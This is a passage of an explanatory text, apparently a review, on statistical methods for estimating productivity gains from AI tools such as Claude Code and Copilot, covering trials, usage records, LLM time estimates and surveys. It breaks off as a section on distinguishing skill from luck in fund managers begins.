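Support agents who used the AI resolved 2.5 issues an hour and non-users resolved 1.7, which suggests a gain of 47%. But 0.3 of that 0.8 gap existed before anyone had the AI. The users' own rate rose from 2.0 before they had the AI to 2.5 after, which suggests a gain of 25%. That is also too high, because agents get faster with experience. Those who never had the AI went from about 1.8 issues an hour when they joined to about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

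A before-and-after comparison is even less reliable when people adopt the AI because their work is about to change. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the month a developer first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some developers may have installed Claude Code because they had already decided to build something in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu call their estimates associations.

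People also take up tools when they are busy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call this activity bias in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, where they measure it with tools that contain no AI. In the first week after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, their commits (saved bundles of code changes) were 137% above normal, relative to similar developers. For Docker, a tool for packaging software, the figure was 413%. Both surges had largely faded after about five weeks. An analyst who looked only at the first month would have mistaken the surge in commits for a large productivity gain from GitHub Pro.

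### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the manager at the invented company finds the averages from before the AI arrived:

| Tasks a week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10.5 | 12 | +1.5 |
| Non-users | 7.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Gap | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the users' change minus the non-users' change:

(12 − 10.5) − (8 − 7.5) = 1 task a week

The subtraction removes the 3 tasks that ability and easier work had always added to the users' output, and the half task by which everyone improved. The result, 1 task a week, is much closer to the truth than 4, but it is twice the AI's real contribution of 0.5 because the users' lucky stretch came after they got the AI. If the users had also begun getting easier tasks only when they got the AI, they would have started at 9.5 tasks a week, and the manager would credit the AI with 2.

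The remaining assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the AI, the users' output would have changed by as much as the non-users' did. Nobody can observe this, but analysts can check whether the two groups' output moved together before the AI arrived. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

The estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without the AI, both groups would have grown by the same amount or by the same percentage. If both would have gained half a task, the users would have reached 11 tasks, so the AI's effect is 1 task. If both would have grown by the same percentage, the users would have reached 11.2, so the effect is 0.8.

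With many people and many months, the same calculation becomes a regression:

output of person *i* in month *t* = α_i + δ_t + β·AI_it + error

Here α_i is a constant for each person, δ_t is a constant for each month, and AI_it is 1 once the person has access. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted only for month and location, the AI appeared to add 0.47 resolved issues an hour, or 23.9%. When they added a constant for each person and for each month of experience, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15.2%. More than a third of the first estimate had come from who got the AI and how experienced they were.

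The way the company rolled out the AI makes parallel trends easier to believe here than in most workplaces. Agents needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran them. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait, which meant teammates got the AI at different times. The company also assigned chats to whoever was free, so agents with the AI could not pick the easy ones.

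Managers still chose which agents got the assistant first, and they may have favoured strong or weak ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore re-estimated the gain using only differences in when each agent's team began, which are less likely to depend on how one agent was doing. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues an hour. Favouritism does not seem to explain the gain, but the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

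When a rollout is staggered, the simple regression partly compares people who have just received the AI with people who already have it. If the early group is still improving with practice, the regression subtracts that improvement from the late group's gain and understates the AI's effect. Newer methods avoid this by estimating the person and month constants only from observations without AI, then using them to predict how each user would have performed without it. In the customer-support data, most of these methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple regression.

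### A comparison series made from non-users

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the assistant, the output of users and non-users would have changed by the same amount. A synthetic comparison instead uses past data to estimate how users' output moves with that of non-users, then uses that relationship to predict what users would have produced without the assistant.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, applied this to Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two coding agents that engineers operate by typing commands. They measured merged pull requests, meaning those accepted into the shared code within 28 days. Microsoft's engineers had used earlier forms of Copilot for years, so the baseline is older AI tools rather than no AI.

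The analysis had four steps:

1. Take the engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, 2026, and a sample of engineers who never used one. Keep only those who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout.
2. Split the non-users at random into ten groups and compute each group's average number of merged pull requests per person per day.
3. Over the 461 days before the rollout, fit a model that predicts the adopters' daily average from the ten groups' averages.
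4. Feed the non-users' output from the next 115 days into the same model. The prediction stands in for what the adopters would have merged without the agents.

The adopters merged 24.0% more than the model predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

This removes lasting differences between the two groups, along with holidays, company-wide deadlines and anything else that affects both. It works even if adopters usually respond more strongly than non-users, because the model estimates that difference from the earlier data. But it still assumes that the old relationship would have continued. If many adopters worked on a product that shipped in February, the estimated effect of the agents would include that extra work. The ten groups don't solve this problem because they are random slices of the same pool, so the model cannot give more weight to non-users whose work resembles the adopters'.

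One way to test the method is to pretend the rollout happened on an earlier date, when nothing changed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues moved the rollout back to October 6, 2025 and estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. If the adopters had already been pulling away from their colleagues that autumn, the estimate should have been clearly positive. The interval is consistent with a drift of several percent, but not with one of 24%.

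Adopters were by definition at work in the week of January 5, so an engineer who left the company or went on leave over the new year could only be a non-user. If such people stayed in the comparison pool, they lowered its output just as the rollout began and made the agents look better. The October placebo test would have missed this because everyone in both groups had still been merging code shortly before the rollout.

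### Whether the gain lasts

Output can rise for a few weeks just because people are keen to try something new, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues split the period after the rollout. The gain was 29.4% in February (17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). They conclude that the gain was sustained.

The evidence that the gain faded is weaker than it appears. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for the change between them runs from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so the data are compatible with no fading and with a great deal of it. They are evidence against the gain having disappeared by spring.

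*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that an early gain from the AI code editor Cursor disappeared after two months. The study matched 806 open-source projects whose public files included Cursor settings with 1,380 projects that had no such settings but had shown similar activity. Its difference-in-differences estimates, counted from the month each project adopted Cursor, show commits up by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. The average increase over the whole period was 2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Placebo estimates for the months before adoption showed no divergence between the two groups.

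Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast. The first, that the 2026 agents are better, is plausible. The second is that the Cursor average fell as use spread from enthusiasts to less interested people, a problem avoided by comparing each engineer with himself or herself. This fits the evidence less well, because the Cursor study by He and colleagues measured time from each project's own adoption, so later adopters did not join the average as the months passed. Microsoft's own check for fading also used the synthetic comparison, not the within-person one.

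Developers may also have stopped using Cursor. He et al. could see that a project had a Cursor settings file, but not whether anyone still used the editor. The gain in activity persisted in months when developers edited their Cursor settings, which supports this explanation. However, any month with a settings edit has at least one commit, so those months were bound to look active.

Activity bias is another possible explanation. The matched projects had similar histories, but the matching did not require them to be busy in the month of adoption. Some of the 55.4% increase may therefore be a surge like the one that followed GitHub Pro subscriptions. If so, Cursor's own effect was smaller than 55.4%, and part of the later decline was the end of a busy period.

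### The same person in different weeks

The weakness in both methods so far is the comparison with non-users. The within-person method drops them and compares weeks in which someone used the AI heavily with weeks in which the same person used it little or not at all. At Microsoft, the model was

log(expected merged pull requests of engineer *i* in week *w*) = α_i + τ_w + β_d

where *d* is the number of days that week on which the engineer used an agent, with five or more counted together, and β_0 is zero. As before, α_i is a fixed effect for each engineer. The constant τ_w absorbs whatever affects everyone in a given week, such as a holiday.

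Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more, than in weeks without an agent. Attributing the larger increase to heavier use requires assuming that heavy-use weeks differ from light-use weeks only in how much the engineer used the agent.

An engineer's weeks of heavy and light use probably differ in other ways. For example, she might open an agent that does nothing on every day she writes code, and merge one pull request per coding day. In a week with five coding days, she would have five days of use and five pull requests. In a week with two coding days and three days of meetings, she would have two of each. Her pull requests would rise steeply with her days of use, although the agent is useless. A fixed effect for each engineer can't correct for this because she is the same person in both weeks.

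The shape of Microsoft's curve is a reason to take this seriously. If each day of use multiplied output by the same factor, a 15% gain at three days would imply about 26% at five. The actual gain is almost twice that. People who use an agent all week may hand it larger jobs, but a week with five or more days of use is also a full working week spent largely on code, sometimes including a weekend. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the curve as an association because heavy-use weeks may contain lighter tasks.

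Heilman and colleagues addressed part of the problem in their study of the older Copilot among 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. They added each engineer's weekly hours in code editors and web browsers to the model to compare weeks of similar effort. Compared with weeks of no use, engineers completed 21.0% more pull requests in weeks of low use, 39.4% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of high use. With effort held constant, the curve flattened at high use, whereas the curve for the command-line agents had become steeper there. The tools and the measures of use differ, so this is only a hint that full working weeks account for some of the 50.1%.

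They also ran placebo tests of a different kind. If engineers use more AI of every sort in productive weeks, then using Copilot in Word, Excel or Outlook should also predict pull requests. It barely did, with estimates of no more than about 3%. Likewise, if a team deadline raises both Copilot use and output, an engineer's use should predict how much the rest of the team completes. The estimated effect there was only 1% to 2%.

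Neither test can detect a week in which an engineer happens to have easy, well-defined work that suits Copilot. Heilman and colleagues checked separately for shifts towards easier types of task, and they report that their result is consistent with that test too. They still assume that nothing unmeasured drives both Copilot use and output in the same week, which they say cannot be tested directly. Holding hours constant also excludes part of Copilot's benefit. If Copilot lets an engineer finish in 15 hours what used to take 20, the model does not count the five hours saved. The 40.5% therefore describes output for a given amount of measured effort, not the whole effect of Copilot.

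### Copilot CLI against Claude Code

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the within-person method to compare the two agents. In weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI, they merged 24.9% more pull requests than in their own weeks without an agent (23.0% to 26.8%). For Claude Code, the figure was 11.4% (9.4% to 13.6%). The intervals are far apart, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

However, the comparison includes only engineers who used one agent and never the other. Each person's fixed effect removes differences in how much they usually produce, but not differences in how much they gain from an agent. In the additive model from the first section, the gap is

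difference between the agents + difference in match + difference in what else changes in the weeks of use

Copilot CLI was available much more widely than Claude Code, which went to particular divisions and individuals through a managed programme. Two large divisions received Claude Code broadly. If those divisions have slower code review or harder projects, an agent may add fewer merged pull requests there whatever its quality. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may use the two agents for different work, or that Copilot CLI fits better with how Microsoft operates.

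The comparison also counts any week with at least one day of use. If Copilot CLI users typically opened their agent on four days a week and Claude Code users on two, the pooled curve would predict a gap even if the agents were identical.

On public GitHub projects, Demirer and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Five to seven months after adoption, developers using Claude Code created 145% more pull requests than matched developers from a year earlier, while those using the agent in GitHub's own editor tools created 21% more. That agent is a different product from Copilot CLI, and Demirer and colleagues warn that people who chose Claude Code may be more sophisticated programmers who would gain more from any tool. Because the ranking reversed when the users changed, neither result is much help to a company choosing between products.

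Microsoft's comparison left out the engineers who used both agents. They would have been more informative, because an analyst could compare the two agents when used by the same person. That comparison could still be biased, since someone with two agents may save the harder jobs for one of them. Randomly assigning the agent for each task would solve that problem, and observing people who change teams, as economists do with managers, would help separate out the team's effect.

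Three Microsoft employees wrote the command-line study. Microsoft sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the company that makes Copilot CLI. The researchers disclose this and say that they were under no explicit pressure, but that their employment may have influenced their questions, design and interpretation. Heilman and colleagues also work for Microsoft, and one author worked on both studies, so the agreement between the studies is not independent confirmation. Outside researchers could not easily repeat the work because it relies on internal records.

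### What the counts leave out

AI can inflate a count of pull requests by leading engineers to split up their work, and the choice of what to count can matter more than the choice of method. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of agents that work alongside the developer at several stages of the same process:

| What the analyst counts | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% |
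| Commits | +109% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | +20% |

They attribute the decline to the work people still have to do. Agents write code quickly, but someone has to review it, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. More verbose code may also inflate the first row. More releases do not necessarily mean more value to anyone. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. None of these counts measures time saved, which requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

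Quality can get worse while output rises. In the Cursor projects, the number of possible faults flagged by an automated code checker rose by 30.3%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 41.6%. Both increases lasted after the gain in commits had gone. Much of this came from the projects having more code, but He and colleagues found that complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects of similar size and growth. Complicated code slows down later work, and that slowdown may not show up in a four-month study.

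Customer support has better measures of quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant change, on average, in the share of chats that agents resolved or in customer satisfaction, but the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share with the AI and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where AI use by the top fifth of agents raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. If a customer returns with the same problem and the agent closes both chats, a count of closed chats records two successes.

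An AI assistant can create extra work for people who do not use it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after the preview release of Copilot in 2021, comparing those in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those in other languages. Among occasional contributors, those who had previously done least made 43.5% more commits. Experienced core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits. The preview version was far weaker than today's agents, which produce more code for someone to review but may also make fewer mistakes.

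This kind of spillover also distorts the estimates for users. Suppose the AI raises each user's output by 0.5 tasks a week, and reviewing the additional work lowers each non-user's output by 0.3. The difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of 0.8, because the method assumes that users' output would also have fallen by 0.3 without the AI. If there are as many users as non-users, the company has gained only 0.1 tasks per person. A synthetic comparison made from non-users has the same flaw. Xu and colleagues could detect the burden on reviewers because they compared whole projects, regardless of who in them was using Copilot.

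At Microsoft, teammates' output hardly changed in weeks when an engineer used Copilot heavily, which suggests that the immediate burden on colleagues was small. This finding does not cover reviews that pile up for later weeks, and it comes from the older Copilot. To measure the full burden of command-line agents, a study would need to compare whole teams and include reviewers' time in the outcome.

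## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

Randomized trials and usage records both need people who sometimes work without AI, and Becker and colleagues had trouble recruiting them for METR's second trial. A cheaper method starts from finished work. A language model or a person estimates how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the analyst divides by the time people spent:

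time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

A factor of 3 means that the work took a third of the time it would have taken without AI. The method fills in this missing potential outcome with a guess, so the result can only be as accurate as the guess.

### Seven people and 5,305 transcripts

In February 2026 Amy Deng of METR published a trial run of the method. She used 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. The procedure had four steps:

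1. Divide each person's day into 10-minute windows and count those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A window counts once, however many agents the person was running.
2. Have one model, GPT-4o, summarize what the agent did, keeping the code changes themselves.
3. Have another model, GPT-5, read the shortened transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output.
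4. Divide the second time by the first, for each person and each day.

In METR's second trial, it was unclear whether the time an agent runs by itself should count as working time. The windows exclude that time, but because they count only typing, they also exclude time spent reading the agent's code. Leaving out half an hour of reading makes the speedup factor too high.

GPT-5 was instructed to give no credit for work the user rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent introduced. Someone working without AI would have done none of this. The time staff spent on it still rightly counts as time with AI.

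| Staff member | Time-savings factor | Hours a day with Claude Code | Main agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Allowing for day-to-day uncertainty, the factors range from about 1.5 to 13. Taken literally, A's figures mean that on each of 26 days he did work that would have taken about 130 hours without AI, more than three ordinary working weeks. He often had ten or more sessions open and wrote detailed plans that let agents run alone for hours. Developers in METR's randomized trials worked on one task at a time, so the trials may miss gains from running several agents at once. However, data from seven people cannot show that running more agents caused the higher factors.

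Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against five sets of human estimates covering 34 transcripts. Four staff members judged 26 of their own transcripts, and one judged the other eight from the resulting code and task descriptions. GPT-5 was typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, and the logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. Anthropic found a lower correlation, 0.67, for developers estimating software tasks, but it compared their estimates with recorded times rather than with other estimates. Nobody did the 34 tasks without AI, so Deng's check can't detect errors that people and the model share.

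### A soft upper bound

Deng treats these factors as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. In most of the 34 checks, GPT-5's time estimate was longer than the human's. GPT-5 tends to count a task as successful when the user leaves without complaining, and because it reads each transcript separately, it can count the same work twice if someone starts again in a new session. Staff are also faster at their own specialities than a generic experienced engineer would be. When several staff members estimated their speedup at the end of a working day, every estimate was below the factor calculated from their transcripts.

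People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind. In Deng's check, the staff member who judged eight pull requests put three and a half of them in this category, and those accounted for about 47% of the estimated unassisted time. If such work were worthless, a factor of 5 would shrink to about 2.7. The work was presumably worth something, so the factor for a person like this would be somewhere between 2.7 and 5.

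The estimate must also include work other than coding. Suppose an engineer spends 4 hours coding with a factor of 4, and 4 hours in meetings that AI does not shorten. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, or 2.5 times as long. Her coding factor is only a soft upper bound on her overall gain, which could exceed it if she saved far more time on some other kind of work, such as drafting with a chatbot. Deng doubts that this was true of her colleagues.

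### Pull requests at OpenAI

Transcripts are usually private, but finished code is often public. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It spread those hours evenly over the days on which the contributor had saved changes for that pull request, then added up each day's total. These are the results for 41 core contributors, with 90% intervals:

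| Quarter | Contributor-days | Judged at 12 hours or more | Judged at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7 to 5.8) |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3 to 1.8) |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5 to 2.0) |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1 to 6.5) |
| 2026, second (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8 to 9.9) |

By mid-2026, about one day in twelve produced more work than an engineer could have done by hand in a day without sleeping. Some of these days would occur even without AI. For example, if an engineer works on a change for three 8-hour days and saves it only on the third, all 24 hours are credited to the third day.

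The 24-hour mark is also uncertain because, on the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The models ranked pull requests almost identically, so the rise since late 2025 is more trustworthy than the level. Even the rise may be partly due to new contributors or a change in the work. The intervals are too narrow because they treat each day as independent, although the data for every day come from the same group of 41 people.

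Epoch regards its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. It did not measure how long the engineers worked, so the figures do not give a time-savings factor.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The estimated gain depends heavily on which tasks are used, as the example of the engineer with 4 hours of coding and 4 of meetings shows. Her present day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 150%. If she divided her day the same way before she had AI, that earlier day's work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours instead of 8, a gain of only 60%. Her coding is four times as fast in both calculations, but only the 150% includes the extra coding she now does in the same 4 hours.

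METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before AI ("old tasks"), uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it ("new tasks"), and uplift in the value of what they produce. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the definitions. Let *t*⁰ and *t*¹ be the time that one task of a given kind takes without and with AI, let *x*⁰ and *x*¹ be the number of such tasks a person chooses to do in each case, and let *u* be the value of a whole day's tasks. Summing over all kinds of task,

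uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*⁰*x*⁰ / Σ *t*¹*x*⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*⁰*x*¹ / Σ *t*¹*x*¹

uplift in value = *u*(*x*¹) / *u*(*x*⁰)

In METR's example, an engineer works an 8-hour day writing documents and pull requests, which each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She spends half her day on each with or without AI, so her daily output goes from 4 documents and 4 pull requests to 4 documents and 8 pull requests.

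With AI, her old day would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. Her new day would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is between these two figures, depending on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, or 41%.

The ordering follows from the options she had. With AI, her old day's work fits into 6 hours, so in 8 hours she could do a third more of everything and produce a third more value. She picks the best day available, so her gain is at least 33%. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new day's work in 8 hours, for two-thirds of its value. She chose her old day instead, so it was worth at least that much, and the new day is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one.

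The gap widens the more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other. Suppose a pull request takes 5 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI. With the same value formula, she goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to 4, and her documents stay at 4 a day.

| Time per pull request | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to ½ hour | 8/6, or +33% | 5.66/4, or +41% | 12/8, or +50% |
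| 5 hours to 1 hour | 8/4.8, or +67% | 4/1.79, or +124% | 24/8, or +200% |

The widest gaps come from what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. The apps took minutes instead of months, but he had never thought them worth months of work. Similarly, if an engineer spends one hour of her eight-hour day on a dashboard that would have taken 30 hours by hand, her uplift on new tasks is (7 + 30)/8, or more than fourfold. Her choices show only that the dashboard is worth at least one hour of her other work and less than 30.

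### When the ordering fails

The argument assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, that they know how much AI speeds up each task, that they work the same number of hours, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. None of these assumptions reliably holds in a real office. METR points out that people act on the speedup they perceive, that they may spend time on AI now to learn it for later, and that employers struggle to reward value. The division of work into tasks is also partly arbitrary.

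A mistaken belief about where AI helps can reverse the order. Suppose AI halves the time for a document and does nothing for pull requests, but our engineer believes the opposite. She moves from 4 documents and 4 pull requests to 2 and 7. Her uplift is 8/6, or 33%, on her old tasks and 9/8, or 12.5%, on her new ones, while the value of her day falls by 6%, from √16 to √14. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so they could easily have made such a choice.

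The transcript and repository studies measure uplift on some of the new tasks. METR's randomized trials probably measure something between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones, because the developers already had AI when they listed their tasks. A buyer usually cares about value, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

### From conversations to the whole economy

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) reports time savings that Claude estimated from 100,000 chats. For each chat, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the person took with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with the actual times,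 compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, and it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

Tamkin and McCrory then matched the chats to O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and weighted the tasks by wages. METR condenses the calculation to

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17

where 0.11 is the wage-weighted share of tasks for which people regularly use Claude. This is METR's figure of a 17% aggregate gain. Anthropic published the result as 1.8% a year for ten years, on the assumption that the whole economy adopts AI of 2025 quality over that time.

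The rule behind this, Hulten's theorem, multiplies each task's initial share of costs by the logarithm of its speedup. The logarithm comes from assuming that when a task becomes five times cheaper, people do five times as much of it and go on spending 11% of their time there. Under that assumption the same two inputs give all three measures:

- old tasks: 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.10
- value: 5^0.11 = 1.19
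- new tasks: 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44

The value figure is 19% rather than 17% because the rule gives a gain in logs, and METR rounds it down. METR thinks an estimate built on the pre-AI mix of tasks is probably too high, though it might look cautious, because each O*NET entry groups many different tasks. One entry covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". AI may well write a memo from supplied material in a fifth of the time, but that fivefold gain applies to the memos people bring to Claude, and they bring the ones for which it saves the most time.

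Suppose AI could make only a fifth of the old work in each group five times faster and could not speed up the rest. The aggregate gain would be 0.022 × ln 5, or about 3.5%. People would then shift towards the faster tasks, and an analyst who saw only their chats would still find a fivefold speedup. If this shift is large enough, any speedup in the chats is compatible with almost no gain in value.

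The estimate also omits time people spend checking and improving Claude's work outside the chat. Anthropic (2026) later added data on how often Claude succeeds. Allowing for failures reduces the 1.8 points a year to about 1.0, according to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. But the calculation also assumes AI stays at its 2025 level for a decade, which pushes the estimate down, since models have already improved well past that level.

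### Asking people about value

If transcripts can't show how much value AI added, another option is to ask the people who used it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about speed once and about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

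The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. The lower answers for value are consistent with task substitution, although METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. On one version of the value question, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these answers. Its own staff, who know best how badly people judged their speed in its first trial, reported the lowest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. Two of the value questions should have produced reciprocal answers but didn't. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It was confident that the two whose public output it could see were exaggerating.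 Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought that was better described as more output than as more valuable output.

The respondents were not a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. The figure for March 2025 also calls for caution because it resembles what developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when the trial measured a slowdown. The populations differ, so the trial does not refute the survey, but agreement between two sets of beliefs is weak evidence for either.

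AI companies use such surveys in their safety reports. METR (2026) reviewed the one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may view the gain less personally.

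### The share AI does and the amount it adds

Companies often report a simpler number, the share of work that AI does. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

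When AI writes 90% of the code, the productivity gain could be almost any size. If AI's part takes no human time and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, engineers produce the same code in a tenth of the time. If they spend all the time they save checking AI's code, they gain nothing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive at that share, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

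The 45-fold rise in code is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their projects, and their code with them. So if code grew 45-fold, either much of it is code that the old way of working did not need, or the proportions have changed. Some of the new code may be valuable, but we cannot tell how much from its quantity.

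Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements, alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the concern is a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" by making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

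This kind of share measures who does the work and who makes the decisions, not whether AI-led projects go better or worse than they would have under a human lead. Anthropic is also measuring itself, though it plans to have independent evaluators monitor the numbers. The share may still be more useful than a productivity estimate for tracking how much control people have handed over.

Faster work by each researcher doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough. The two estimates imply very different amounts of progress from the same staff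 survey.

METR instead looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate as about twice the company's previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

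The 80% is the least certain of these numbers. METR could compare Anthropic only with its own past, when its staff, methods and computing power were also different, so METR had to judge how much each of those differences mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

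## Telling skill from luck: the methods used on fund managers

Trials, usage records and time estimates are mostly used to estimate an average effect, and luck has less influence on an average as the data grow. Its influence doesn't shrink this way when someone picks the best result out of many. If a company gives AI to 200 teams, a few of them would have had an excellent quarter without it. But the company will hear most about the team whose output rose by 30%, and the vendor will want to feature that team in its advertising.

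Investors also have to tell skill from luck. By January 2005 the United States had over 4,500 equity mutual funds, and with that many, some will beat the market for years by chance. *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* (Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a fund that beats its benchmarks by 10% a year for five years. That record is extremely impressive if the fund was chosen in advance, but much less so if it is the best of 1,000 funds.

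### Excess return

A fund's raw return says little about its manager. As Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, point out, a fund can earn more on average just by borrowing money and buying more shares, which investors can do for themselves with an index. Economists therefore work out what a mechanical portfolio with the same exposures would have earned. The usual tool is Mark Carhart's four-factor model, a regression with one line per month:

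R_it − R_ft = a_i + b_i(R_Mt − R_ft) + s_i·SMB_t + h_i·HML_t + m_i·MOM_t + e_it

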